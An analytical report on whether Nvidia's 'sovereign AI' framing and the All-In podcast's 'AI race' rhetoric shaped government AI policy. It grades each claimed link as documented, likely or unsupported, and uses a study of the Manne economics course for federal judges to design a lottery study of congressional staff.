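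Similar European terms are much older than "sovereign AI". French writers were using *souveraineté numérique*, or digital sovereignty, in the early 2010s, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 gave the idea more force. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen promised "technological sovereignty" in her programme for the European Commission, and Germany and France started Gaia-X, a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies. By 2021 scholars had written enough about data sovereignty for a review article, which Jang cites. European officials who said "sovereign AI" in 2024 were therefore adding "AI" to a term their ministries already used.

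Nvidia's meaning of "sovereign AI" is narrower than the European one. Huang's covers who owns the data, the model and the local culture inside it, while the European meaning also covers who supplies the equipment. A country can be sovereign in Huang's sense while buying all its chips from Nvidia. So if a government programme treats American chips as no threat to sovereignty, its meaning is closer to Nvidia's, wherever the term came from.

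### Nvidia's events for governments

In February 2024 Huang spoke with Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Caulfield reported in *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on Nvidia's own blog, that more than 4,000 delegates from 150 countries attended. Huang said that every country needed to own the production of its intelligence. Al Olama replied, "We completely subscribe to that vision," and said this was why the UAE was "moving aggressively on creating large language models".

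Al Olama heard the framing and endorsed it in public. But the talk did not start the policy, because a research institute funded by Abu Dhabi's government had released its Falcon language models the year before. The UAE government also runs the summit, so it chose to put Huang on stage. On the day of the talk, a subsidiary of Dubai's electricity and water authority announced an agreement to build a data centre with Nvidia, which the two sides must have negotiated before he spoke.

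In the six months before his stop in Dubai, Huang had met leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, according to Caulfield. The timing is most interesting in Canada, whose government announced C$2 billion for AI computing in April 2024, including a new "Canadian AI Sovereign Compute Strategy". Canadian officials had probably heard Huang's pitch by then. But Canadian researchers had been asking for more domestic computing power for years, and nobody has published a draft showing when "sovereign" entered the text.

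Nvidia then held a Sovereign AI Summit at a hotel in San Jose on 20 March 2025, during its annual conference. Nvidia's advance programme advertised ministers and policymakers from more than ten nations. Officials from Britain, Denmark, India and Japan were to explain how they were advancing their national AI agendas, and technology companies were to describe models built for their own languages. In another session, an Nvidia executive was to lead a discussion with the governors of Michigan and Mississippi.

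The officials on stage were already familiar with the phrase "sovereign AI". Two months earlier, the British government had accepted a recommendation to create a national unit called UK Sovereign AI. For a minister in the audience, the example of fellow officials who had already committed money was probably more persuasive than a sales talk. But the company chose which governments spoke, and ministers from countries that had considered such a project and rejected it would also have been useful speakers.

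A phrase can enter government without any event, as happened in South Korea. Naver, the country's largest search company, had been promoting sovereign AI, and its cloud business was on the programme in San Jose. In June 2025 South Korea's new president made Ha Jung-woo, who had led AI research at Naver and championed the idea, his senior secretary for AI. The government then started a competition to build national models. English-language reports usually call these models "sovereign", but the Korean title uses a word closer to "independent", so searching only English texts would make the official wording seem closer to Nvidia's than it is.

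"AI factory" should be easier to trace than "sovereign AI" because it is an odder phrase. Huang uses it for a data centre that takes in data and produces intelligence. The European Commission started its own "AI factories" in 2024, and in 2025 it proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", The Economist reported. The Commission probably borrowed the phrase from Huang, but two Harvard professors had already used it in a 2020 management book, and the Commission's factories differ somewhat from Huang's because they are supercomputing centres with services for start-ups and researchers.

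| Date | Event | Link someone might draw | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First article in Jang's collection | Nvidia coined the phrase | Unsupported |
| From late 2023 | Huang pitches the idea to governments | Nvidia helped to spread the phrase | Likely |
| February 2024 | Huang's talk in Dubai | The UAE's AI minister heard the framing from Huang | Documented |
| February 2024 | Huang's talk in Dubai | The talk led the UAE to build its own models | Unsupported |
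| April 2024 | Canada announces its sovereign compute strategy | Canada took the word from Huang | Unsupported |
| 2024–2025 | European "AI factories" and "gigafactories" | The Commission borrowed the term from Nvidia | Likely |
| March 2025 | Sovereign AI Summit in San Jose | Britain took the phrase from the summit | Unsupported |

### Would governments have spent the money anyway?

Nvidia has much to gain from the "sovereign AI" framing. The Economist reported in mid-2025 that the investment bank Jefferies estimated sovereign projects could bring the company a total of about $200 billion over the coming years. Government orders would also protect Nvidia if its largest customers, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, came to rely on chips of their own design. By mid-2025 Nvidia counted at least 20 countries pursuing sovereign AI, and in two months five governments had taken part in deals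 to build local infrastructure.

Governments have reasons for wanting sovereign AI that do not depend on Nvidia. Some want to catch up with America. Others, including India, worry that models trained mostly on English text will reflect foreign values. Health officials do not want patients' records going into foreign systems. The head of the company that runs Denmark's national AI supercomputer told The Economist that small companies and research institutes are "always at the back of the line" for computing power. Europe had set up a joint supercomputer programme in 2018, so some of the spending now labelled sovereign AI may be a continuation of earlier spending.

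Both The Economist and Jang doubt that "sovereign AI" projects deliver sovereignty. Nvidia makes about 90% of commercially available AI chips, and its only serious rival, AMD, is also American. Jang found that the news coverage rarely mentioned this dependence or the licences that American export rules require. This omission is the best evidence that the framing helps Nvidia, because a debate about whose culture a model reflects leaves little room to ask who can cut off the supply of chips.

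To show that the phrase "sovereign AI" affected policy, a researcher would need to find a government that bought more, or bought differently, because it had started to think in terms of sovereignty. The researcher could compare budget papers from before and after the change of label. For now, the claim that the phrase affects spending is unsupported.

### One chip deal under two names

In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, flew to the Middle East and agreed to a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the UAE. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) reported that some White House officials feared China would get access to the technology. Sacks praised the deal on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. "I would define winning as the whole world consolidates around the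 American A.I.," he said.

Nvidia's customers could describe the purchase as sovereignty, while the American who negotiated it saw a victory in the AI race because it tied the customers to American technology. The two descriptions can't both be wholly right, but Nvidia benefited from either.

The officials who objected also wanted America to win, but for them that meant keeping advanced chips away from China, while Sacks wanted to sell American chips as widely as possible. According to the Times, he echoed Huang in White House meetings, arguing that the best way to beat China was to flood the world with American technology. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, replied that he had formed his views by talking to many people. Huang likely influenced Sacks, but the word "race" can't have settled the policy by itself, since both sides used it.

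### How old the "AI race" is

People were already arguing about an AI race when *All-In* began in 2020. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, published a paper on the dangers of race rhetoric. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, who later founded SCSP, gave Congress a report on how to win "the artificial intelligence era". Policymakers in Washington could therefore have learned the phrase without the podcast or the July 2025 summit.

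The podcast could have changed what people meant by winning and who was present when they decided. Those changes are harder to trace than a phrase.

### *All-In* as a policy channel

Researchers can check what was said on a branded podcast more easily than at a conference, because every episode is dated and recorded and they don't have to rely on an attendee's memory. It is harder to find out which officials listened. *All-In* had about six million downloads a month in 2025, but there is no list of the officials among its listeners, and officials don't file a disclosure form for listening as they may for a trip. Exposure is documented only for officials who appeared on the show or talked about it.

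Many officials did appear on the podcast. In March 2025 two of its hosts, David Friedberg and Chamath Palihapitiya, walked around the White House and interviewed Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave them an interview of nearly two hours, and the agriculture and interior secretaries followed about two months later. That September *All-In* released footage of a private Oval Office tour with Trump. Much of the influence in these episodes could have run from the government to the audience, since officials used the show to explain their plans to investors.

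Sacks was both a source of this language and a channel for it. He held a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in 2024, and Trump appeared on *All-In* two weeks later. After the election Sacks joined the administration as an unpaid "special government employee", a status for temporary outside advisers that let him continue at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him two ethics waivers, which described his remaining holdings as "not so substantial" as to influence his work. The Times counted 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI.

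Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks has denied positioning himself to profit. Hoffman told the Times that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money. She said he had given up podcast revenue related to AI and crypto, including sponsorships, but could still share in sales of event tickets and of the podcast's tequila. The Times estimated that ticket sales for the show's annual conference rose from about $15 million to $21 million in 2025. Sacks therefore had a financial interest in the podcast's success while his government job was making it better known.

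### Who paid for the July 2025 summit

Sacks first wanted *All-In* to host the summit alone. According to a proposal the Times saw, the podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events at a gathering with Trump and AI executives. Two people with knowledge of the episode told the newspaper that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, asked for a co-host because she feared the event would look like an official endorsement of the podcast. Sacks then approached the Hill and Valley Forum about co-hosting.

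This made the summit look more independent than it was. The Hill and Valley Forum holds an annual conference for technology companies and officials, and one of its founders, Jacob Helberg, was by then Trump's nominee for a senior State Department post. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, reported that Helberg was on stage with the podcast's hosts. The forum's 2025 conference had featured Huang's plans for AI infrastructure and a session on "AI Factories & the Return of US Manufacturing", so Nvidia's term was available to American legislators too.

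Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored the summit. The organisers would not tell the Times how much they paid. Hoffman said that *All-In* lost money on the event and that "no V.I.P. reception occurred", so there is evidence that the $1 million price was offered but not that anyone paid it. The exchange also published its own coverage. The company chiefs whom NYSE lists include the head of Resemble AI, which the Times found among Sacks's holdings. This does not show that Sacks's holding got Resemble AI on to the list, but outsiders could check overlaps like this one if the sponsorship agreement and guest list were public.

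Officials at the summit heard the phrase "winning the AI race" because it was the event's title. As the event began, Sacks said, "The consequences of losing the race are unthinkable." The White House published its plan the same day, so nothing said on stage could have influenced its text.

### Phrases from the podcast and the plan's text

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) uses "race" six times in its two-page introduction, including once for the 1960s space race, to which it compares the AI race. Only two of the six are the exact phrase "AI race", so a search for that phrase would miss most of them. The introduction ends by calling the race "America's to win" and the plan a "roadmap to victory". Sacks signed it with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

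*Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) reported that Sacks had been attacking "woke AI" for more than a year. His complaint is the strongest case for tracing the plan's agenda to investors' podcasts. In February 2024, after Google's image generator drew America's founders as Black and Native American men, Sacks complained that the software was "so programmed with diversity and inclusion" that it could not give accurate answers. Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, JD Vance and Republican lawmakers took up the same complaint. In the plan, the White House proposed to buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", and an order that Trump signed the same day had "Woke AI" in its title. The public comments show that hardly anyone outside this circle had asked for these measures.

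The idea of winning by selling also appears in both the podcast and the plan. Two months after Sacks gave his definition on the podcast, the plan aimed to make American AI the worldwide "gold standard" and ensure that allies build on it. But Sacks was already in office in May 2025 and working on the plan, so he may have been describing government policy before it was published. An earlier remark of his on the show matches the plan less closely. He compared trying to stop technology to "ordering the tides to stop" and added that if America didn't do it, somebody else would. The plan rests on the same assumption, but much of the national-security establishment also shared it.

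None of these passages share a long run of words. A proper comparison would need transcripts of several years of episodes and would have to consider other authors. Goldman credits the plan to Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had worked at Andreessen's investment firm. Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, describes himself as the plan's main staff drafter and had published a newsletter on AI policy before he joined. His old articles may be a better place than the podcast to look for the plan's phrases.

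| Date | Event | Link someone might draw | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Politicians, scholars and a US commission discuss an AI race | The phrase began on *All-In* | Unsupported |
| February 2024 | Sacks attacks diversity rules in Google's software | His complaint contributed to the 2025 order on "woke AI" | Likely |
| Early 2025 | Sacks joins the White House | A podcast host helped to produce the plan | Documented |
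| May 2025 | Sacks defines winning on *All-In* | The podcast gave the government this definition | Unsupported |
| July 2025 | Washington summit | Officials heard "winning the AI race" there | Documented |
| July 2025 | Washington summit | Officials learned the phrase there | Unsupported |

### Whose requests the plan met

The White House had asked the public what the plan should contain, and it received 10,068 comments by 15 March 2025. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the whole set by type of author and by outlook. In an earlier test, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on the type of author about 99% of the time and on outlook about 85%.

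Their categories can be misleading. "Civil society" covers 9,318 comments, including nearly all those from private individuals, all those from trade associations, and those from companies such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The model was also instructed to label talk of a global AI race as the outlook of a "national security hawk", so a company that used the race as an argument against regulation could be put in the wrong group.

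The close reading shows that companies agreed America should lead, but not on how. OpenAI, Meta and Google wanted federal law to override state AI laws. IBM and Microsoft preferred voluntary standards and backed the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. Anthropic asked for compulsory tests of models that might threaten national security. Civil rights groups asked for enforceable audits and redress for people harmed by AI.

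Carvão and colleagues finished in June, a month before the plan came out. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared 755 comments from organisations with the final plan. The table combines IAPP's findings with the plan's wording and the requests that Carvão and colleagues recorded.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Build data centres and power supply faster | Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic | Met |
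| Support openly released models | Meta, IBM | Met |
| Train and retrain workers | Amazon, Google, universities | Met |
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Meta, Google, venture capital firms | Partly met, by steering some federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules |
| Require security tests of powerful models | Anthropic | Partly met, with government evaluations but no new duty on developers |
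| Keep NIST's risk framework | Microsoft, IBM | Partly met, with references to diversity, misinformation and climate change removed |
| Require audits for bias | Civil rights groups | Not met |
| Protect copyright holders | Most individuals | Not mentioned |
| Pass a federal privacy law | Many organisations | Not included |

The plan reflected companies' concerns much more than individuals'. According to IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright. The plan did not mention it, although Trump discussed it in his speech that day. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to compare the topics in the comments with those in the plan, and similarly found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

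A match between requests and results is still weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can suit a group's wishes even if that group hasn't captured the regulator. Before the administration asked for comments, Trump had already promised in a January 2025 order to remove barriers and keep America dominant, and some companies probably wrote their comments to suit that direction. Two of the plan's more striking features had little support in the comments. Few organisations had given priority to "woke AI", and IAPP was surprised by the instruction to review the Federal Trade Commission's past cases against companies.

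A draft of the plan written in early March, before most comments arrived, would settle much of this. The White House science office is subject to freedom of information requests, so a researcher can at least ask for one.

### The critics and the administration

The day before the launch, 95 groups, including unions, parents' organisations and privacy campaigners, signed a resolution calling for a "People's AI Action Plan". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which helped lead the effort, predicted that the government's plan would come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". She was right about energy and permits but missed the parts of the plan that industry had not asked for. She made a better point about the framing, saying that whenever people ask about jobs, water or children, the reply is "But what about China?"

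*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a later study co-written by Carvão, similarly argues that presenting AI as a race only one country can win makes caution look unpatriotic and pushes sceptics out of the debate. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accused Sacks in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering policy to benefit the industry. Some on the right agreed. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told the Times that the "tech bros" were out of control.

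The administration argues that the contest is real. The White House wrote in the plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. This is a serious argument, because other countries' engineers do build on whatever chips and models are most widely available, and China's companies were offering good models free of charge. A White House spokeswoman said that Sacks had dealt with his conflicts of interest and that his insights were invaluable. The weakness in the race argument is that the plan does not define a finishing line, so the government can invoke the race against any delay for as long as it likes.

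### Both framings in late 2026

The race framing had its hardest test in May 2026, when the White House considered checking the most advanced models before release because Anthropic's Mythos model was so capable. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity and could slow American companies while China raced ahead. This is the closest either case comes to showing an effect on policy, since Trump heard the race argument just before he changed the plan. It seems likely that the argument influenced him, although he disliked regulation anyway and the companies would have objected to the cost of a delay under any framing. Sacks also had direct access to Trump, so the argument didn't need a podcast or a summit to reach him.

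Sacks had left his White House post by then. He became co-chair of the president's science council, on which Friedberg also serves, and in September Palihapitiya was among the names circulating for a new post of AI czar. That month Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and the *All-In* hosts spent much of their next episode calling the reaction to his warning an organised "doomer" campaign. Three days later Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as a "hoax" in his call to Huang at the show's summit. This sequence is consistent with the podcast influencing Trump, but he could have got the same view directly from Huang or Sacks. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts, and that his open line to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

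The race framing also became more partisan. Basu reported a fear inside AI companies that warnings about catastrophic risk would come to sound like opposition to Trump. The podcast's moderator, Jason Calacanis, often criticises Trump on Iran and inflation, though he shares his co-hosts' view that AI is revolutionary.

"Sovereign AI" has entered official language more quietly, through programme names. Canada's compute strategy and Britain's Sovereign AI unit both have budgets that run beyond 2026, so the phrase will keep appearing in their governments' papers whether or not Nvidia still uses it. Jang's count stops in April 2025, before the busiest months for deals. A repeat of the count should record whether each article mentions where the chips come from, because that would show whether journalists and officials have begun to question what Nvidia means by "sovereign".

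The phrase "winning the AI race" has become harder to count because Trump's order of September 2026 made "super intelligence" the standard federal term. A search for "AI race" will miss any agency that now uses the new term to write about the same race.

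## Testing whether attendance changes what officials write

Dates, contacts and matching words can show that Nvidia or *All-In* could have influenced an official, but not what the official would have written without the event. A researcher has to estimate that from other people. Comparing officials who attended with officials who did not is usually misleading, because the people who attend an AI event often work on AI already, as with the aides invited to Austin.

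Good measurements from American judges show that people who attend a course can differ from those who don't before it starts. Almost half of federal judges attended the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week course that ran from 1976 to 1998. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) compares what judges wrote and decided before and after they went. Even before the course, future attendees used more economics language than colleagues on the same court who never went, by 0.09 of a standard deviation (a unit for how much opinions typically vary). They also voted against labour and environmental agencies about four percentage points less often. Comparing the two groups only after the course would have wrongly attributed this existing difference in language to the course and missed part of any shift in the attendees' votes.

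### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in people who received something with the change in people who did not. The table uses invented numbers for how often two groups of legislative offices wrote "AI factory" per 10,000 words, before and after a summit that only one group attended.

| | Two years before | Year before | Year after | Change after the summit |
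|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that attended | 4 | 6 | 14 | +8 |
| Offices that did not | 2 | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Gap | 2 | 2 | 5 | +3 |

The attendees' rate rose from 6 to 14, while the rate in the other offices, which did not attend the summit, rose from 4 to 9. The estimated effect of attendance is the difference between those increases, 8 − 5 = 3. Comparing the two groups only after the summit would have given 5, and comparing attendees only with their own past would have given 8.

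The answer of 3 is right only if the attendees' rate would also have risen by 5 had they stayed away. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but both groups' rates rose by 2 in the year before the summit, which gives the assumption some support. If the attendees' rate had already been climbing faster, the estimate would have included a rise that was under way before the summit. Even when past trends match, the assumption could still fail, for example if the attendees joined an AI committee in the month of the summit.

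The result also depends on the scale. The attendees' rate rose by 133% and the others' by 125%, so a researcher comparing percentage increases would find almost no effect. It is best to choose the scale before seeing the results.

### A course for judges on a Florida beach

Henry Manne, a law professor, founded the course at the University of Miami's Law and Economics Center, which later moved to Emory and then to George Mason University. Law and economics analyses legal rules in terms of costs, incentives and efficiency, and in the 1970s its leading scholars were often critical of regulation. Much of the funding came from pro-business foundations and corporations. Ash and colleagues quote Manne's recollection that he wrote to eleven large companies, stressing antitrust law, and received $10,000 from each.

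*The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler, 1999) describes the first session, at a resort on Key Largo. The centre paid all expenses. At meals, instructors sat at different tables so they could steer the conversation towards economics. The lecturers included the Nobel laureates Milton Friedman, on the right, and Paul Samuelson, on the left, but the teaching was less balanced than those names suggest. George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that Manne gave liberal economists unfamiliar topics, and added, "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous."

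Manne invited every federal judge and admitted them in the order they applied. According to Butler, he wanted to avoid accusations of recruiting judges whom donors had targeted or favouring appeal judges over trial judges. Only 19 came to the first session, though he had hoped for 25. But from 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take, and later applicants had to wait for another session. The year in which a judge attended therefore depended partly on how quickly the judge had applied, which makes the course useful for research. Butler is a sympathetic source, since he later directed the course and calls Manne his benefactor and mentor, although he also says he once angrily resigned from working for Manne.

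### How Ash and colleagues measured the effect

Ash and colleagues studied about 200,000 circuit court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million district court criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. Circuit courts hear appeals in panels of three judges, and a single judge handles each district court case. Both kinds of court assign most cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course could not pick cases that suited their new ideas. Random assignment of cases does not make attendance random, so the study still needs a good comparison group.

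Their basic equation treats each outcome as a sum:

outcome = judge's usual level + court's level that year + γ × attended + other controls + error

"Attended" is 0 before a judge takes the course and 1 afterwards. Including the judge's usual level controls for lasting differences between judges, and including the court's level controls for whatever was happening in that court that year. The estimate of γ is the average change associated with attendance.

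Ash and colleagues left judges who never attended out of their main comparison after finding that they were on different trends, partly because younger judges had often learned economics at law school. Instead, they compared judges who had just attended with judges who went in other years, mostly within six years before or after the course. The results therefore apply only to the kind of judge who wanted to go.

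To measure economics language, Ash and colleagues started with terms that the legal scholar Robert Ellickson had used to identify law-and-economics articles, such as "transaction costs" and "externalities". Most opinions contained few or none of these terms, so counting them was nearly useless. The researchers instead used word embeddings, in which software gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, so "markets" is closer to "economics" than "constitution" is. An opinion's score measures how close its language is to Ellickson's terms, so judges can raise their scores without using any of them.

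As a check, the researchers read the highest-scoring sentences from a sample of about 80,000. Nearly all were about prices, costs or efficiency, but one in the top ten was about when a worker who still has a job counts as totally disabled. They also built a second measure by training software to recognise opinions in regulation and labour cases. The two measures agree in direction, but the second explains only about 1% of the variation in the first. Such a score can show an average shift across thousands of opinions but should not be used to judge a single opinion.

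### What changed after the course

The accepted manuscript, dated October 2024, gives the main estimates with their standard errors, from which the 95% ranges in the table follow.

| Outcome | Period compared | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal opinions | Within six years | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Economics language in appeal opinions | All years | +0.03 standard deviations | −0.16 to 0.21 |
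| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Within six years | +16 points | 3 to 29 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | All years | +17 points | 8 to 27 |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | Within six years | +30 points | 5 to 56 |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | All years | +5 points | −9 to 19 |
| Prison sentence given | Within five years | +6 points | 1 to 12 |
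| Length of sentence | Within five years | +20% | 0% to 43% |

The rise in economics language was largest before 1987, when the ideas were newer, at nearly half a standard deviation. Across all years, it was close to zero. The effect may have worn off, or other judges may have caught up, since every judge in this comparison eventually attended. Ash and colleagues accept that their design can only measure short-run effects.

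Votes against agencies changed by a similar amount over both periods, but the average for this outcome across all judges was already 87%, so an average judge could rise by only 13 points. The true effect is therefore either smaller than 16 points or concentrated among judges who started well below average.

The estimates also depend on the weighting. Ash and colleagues gave every judge equal weight in each year, however many cases the judge heard. When they counted every vote equally instead, the effect on votes against agencies vanished (−1 point, with a range from −6 to 4), and the effect on language fell to 0.10 of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. They attribute the difference to larger effects in the early years, when there were fewer cases. This explains the language result well but the vote result less well, because the estimate for votes before 1987 is almost the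 same as the main one. When the most extreme weights were limited, the effect on votes was about 12 points.

The increase in prison sentences does not depend on weighting. Both it and the effect on votes against agencies remain when the judges who never attended are included, but the effect on language disappears. The course spent little time on criminal law, but law and economics treats punishment mainly as a deterrent, which may have made judges more willing to send people to prison. Ash and colleagues found a smaller, uncertain increase for drug crimes, which they connect to Friedman, who always opened his lectures with the case for legalising drugs. However, the difference between drug crimes and other crimes is small enough to be chance.

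They also calculate that the course could account for 10% of the rise in conservative rulings between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. That figure rests on the estimate of 5 points for all years, whose range includes zero, so the true share could be zero.

### Findings that changed between drafts

People often repeat claims from early versions of this study. The best known is that trained judges passed their economics language to colleagues. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) reported this in a draft, and Naidu and Ash wrote in a 2018 essay, *As if the Last 30 Years Never Happened*, that fellow panel members took up "simplistic versions of economics ideas". In December 2022 the Toulouse School of Economics issued a working paper that included the claim, but its text is dated March 2019. The National Bureau of Economic Research had already issued a newer draft in 2022 that no longer included the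 claim in its abstract.

In the accepted manuscript, Ash and colleagues find "little evidence" that economics language spread from judges who had attended to their colleagues. They tested whether judges used more of it when a larger share of the other judges on their court had attended. Moving from none to all of them would change the score by 0.02 of a standard deviation, with a range from −0.21 to 0.25. They also found no evidence of spread within three-judge panels. The ranges are wide enough to allow some spread. The manuscript still describes a 1981 opinion, full of textbook material on marginal cost, by a judge who had not attended but had sat with one who had, though this is now only anecdotal evidence.

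Other findings remain, but in weaker form. In 2017 they reported that trained judges gave sentences 20% longer after *United States v. Booker*, the 2005 Supreme Court decision that gave judges more freedom in sentencing. The accepted manuscript has a similar figure, but it covers 1992 to 2003, before that decision, and is only borderline significant. The 2022 abstract listed more lenient antitrust rulings and more conservative decisions in economics cases, but the published abstract omits both. In the manuscript, they describe the antitrust results as mostly noisy and warn that the conservative-vote results come from a small sample.

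### Objections to the study

Judges chose when to apply, and a judge who was already becoming more conservative might have applied for that reason. Ash and colleagues reply that the organisers did not pick judges, that the course was often full, and that the appointing president's party did not predict the year a judge attended. Among judges who had yet to attend, neither the use of economics language nor votes against agencies varied with the year they would go. Older judges went earlier, so some versions of the analysis adjust for age.

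These replies are good but not conclusive. Judges' votes against agencies were already shifting in the three years before attendance. The shift disappears in several alternative versions of the analysis, including one that gives each judge a separate trend, but Ash and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out that judges were already moving in that direction. They also knew who attended but not who applied or when, so they could not compare the last judges admitted to each session with the first ones turned away.

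A second objection is that the two-week basic course may not account for the whole effect. Judges who completed it could take advanced courses in subjects such as antitrust and corporate finance, and the centre sent them reading material and invitations to other events. Too few judges took each advanced course to estimate its effect separately, so Ash and colleagues concede that these courses may explain part of the result. Their figures are therefore best read as the combined effect of the basic course and the later contact with the centre that it led to.

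Another possibility is that good teaching changed the judges and the sponsors' interests had little to do with it. Jon Murphy argued in a 2025 comment on Econlib, an economics website, that the course made expert testimony easier to understand and helped judges improve their rulings. Murphy disclosed having attended a parallel programme run by the same centre. Earlier research supports this view, as it found that parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with economics training. However, later judges did not cite attendees' opinions more often. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the course for explaining regression analysis, a statistical method. But Ash and colleagues found no increase in statistical language, which suggests that judges learned concepts more than techniques.

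Ash and colleagues argue that economics persuaded judges because it was rigorous and its teachers had reputations to protect. They say the course taught only mainstream economics, and that whether the new rulings were better depends on one's view of the law. No judges in the study took the same course with neutral funding, so it can't separate the effects of the teaching from those of the sponsorship. The sponsorship clearly increased exposure to the teaching, though, because it paid for the hotel.

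*Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court* (Cao 2020), a replication using the same method on district judges, found no significant effect of the course, which Cao attributes to too little data. The law school a judge had attended was a better predictor of economics language. Ash and colleagues did find more economics language in district opinions after the course, but this result became insignificant when they added controls for judges' backgrounds.

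### What carries over to a half-day AI summit

The size of the effect on judges does not carry over to AI summits, which offer a few hours of speeches to a distracted audience. A New York Times reporter who covered an early session of the judges' course described six-day weeks, with classes from nine in the morning until sometimes ten at night. Manne believed that nobody could learn economics in two or three days, and worried that such a short course would do more harm than good. The Law & Economics Center has since offered judges a three-day *Short Course on Economics for Judges*, so there may soon be a way to test his view. The sponsored symposia studied in medicine are closer in length to a summit, but the outcome in that research is physicians' prescribing, not their language.

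Judges are also easier to study than legislative aides. They have life tenure, sign their opinions and decide many similar cases that they did not choose. Aides write text that someone else signs, and an aide who becomes interested in AI can start writing about it more, which would look like an effect of attending.

Some lessons carry over. Experienced officials with secure jobs can change their decisions after a course, even one they expected to be biased. The change in language was strongest while the ideas were new, so a summit is unlikely to have much effect on how often officials use a phrase like "AI race", which is already familiar in Washington. It might have more effect on the use of an unfamiliar definition or testing procedure. Changes in votes may also last longer than changes in language, so a researcher who only counts phrases could miss a policy effect.

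### A study of congressional staff

A good study of AI events would start with a programme that has more applicants than places. Manne's centre taught economics to congressional aides in 1975, before it taught judges, and R Street's six-week AI course is a modern programme of this kind. The organiser would assign places by lottery instead of first come, first served, and offer the losers a place a year later. Both groups would then be made up of people who wanted to attend, and would differ only by chance. The lottery should select whole offices, because aides who work together share drafts, and should balance the groups by party and chamber.

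Before the first class, the researchers would use the slides and reading list to choose about ten phrases that the course teaches and few offices use, along with ten AI phrases that it does not teach. If use of both sets rises equally, the course made aides write more about AI but did not give them its own vocabulary. Two coders who don't know which offices won places would label framings in the same texts.

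The texts would include speeches, press releases, letters, hearing questions and bills from the six months before the course and the year after it. Professional drafters in Congress write much of the legal text of bills, so an office's own words are more likely to survive in a bill's title and opening findings. Many offices will introduce no AI bill in a year, so each aide could also write a one-page memo on the same invented AI proposal before the course and again three months later.

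The study would measure exposure from attendance logs and uptake from memos, speeches and bills. To measure policy effect, coders would record what the office's bills and amendments would do, such as require audits or override state laws.

The number of offices needed depends on how large an effect the researchers hope to find. Suppose that 20% of the offices that lose the draw use at least one taught phrase in the following year. A standard formula gives the number of offices for each group:

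n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of offices using a taught phrase in the two groups. The multiplier 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the course raises the share to 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 80 offices per group. Some winners won't attend, which dilutes the effect, so the last column assumes a fifth of them stay away.

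| Share using a taught phrase | Offices per group | Total | Total if a fifth of winners don't attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% rises to 40% | 80 | 160 | 250 |
| 20% rises to 35% | 135 | 270 | 420 |
| 20% rises to 30% | 290 | 580 | 910 |

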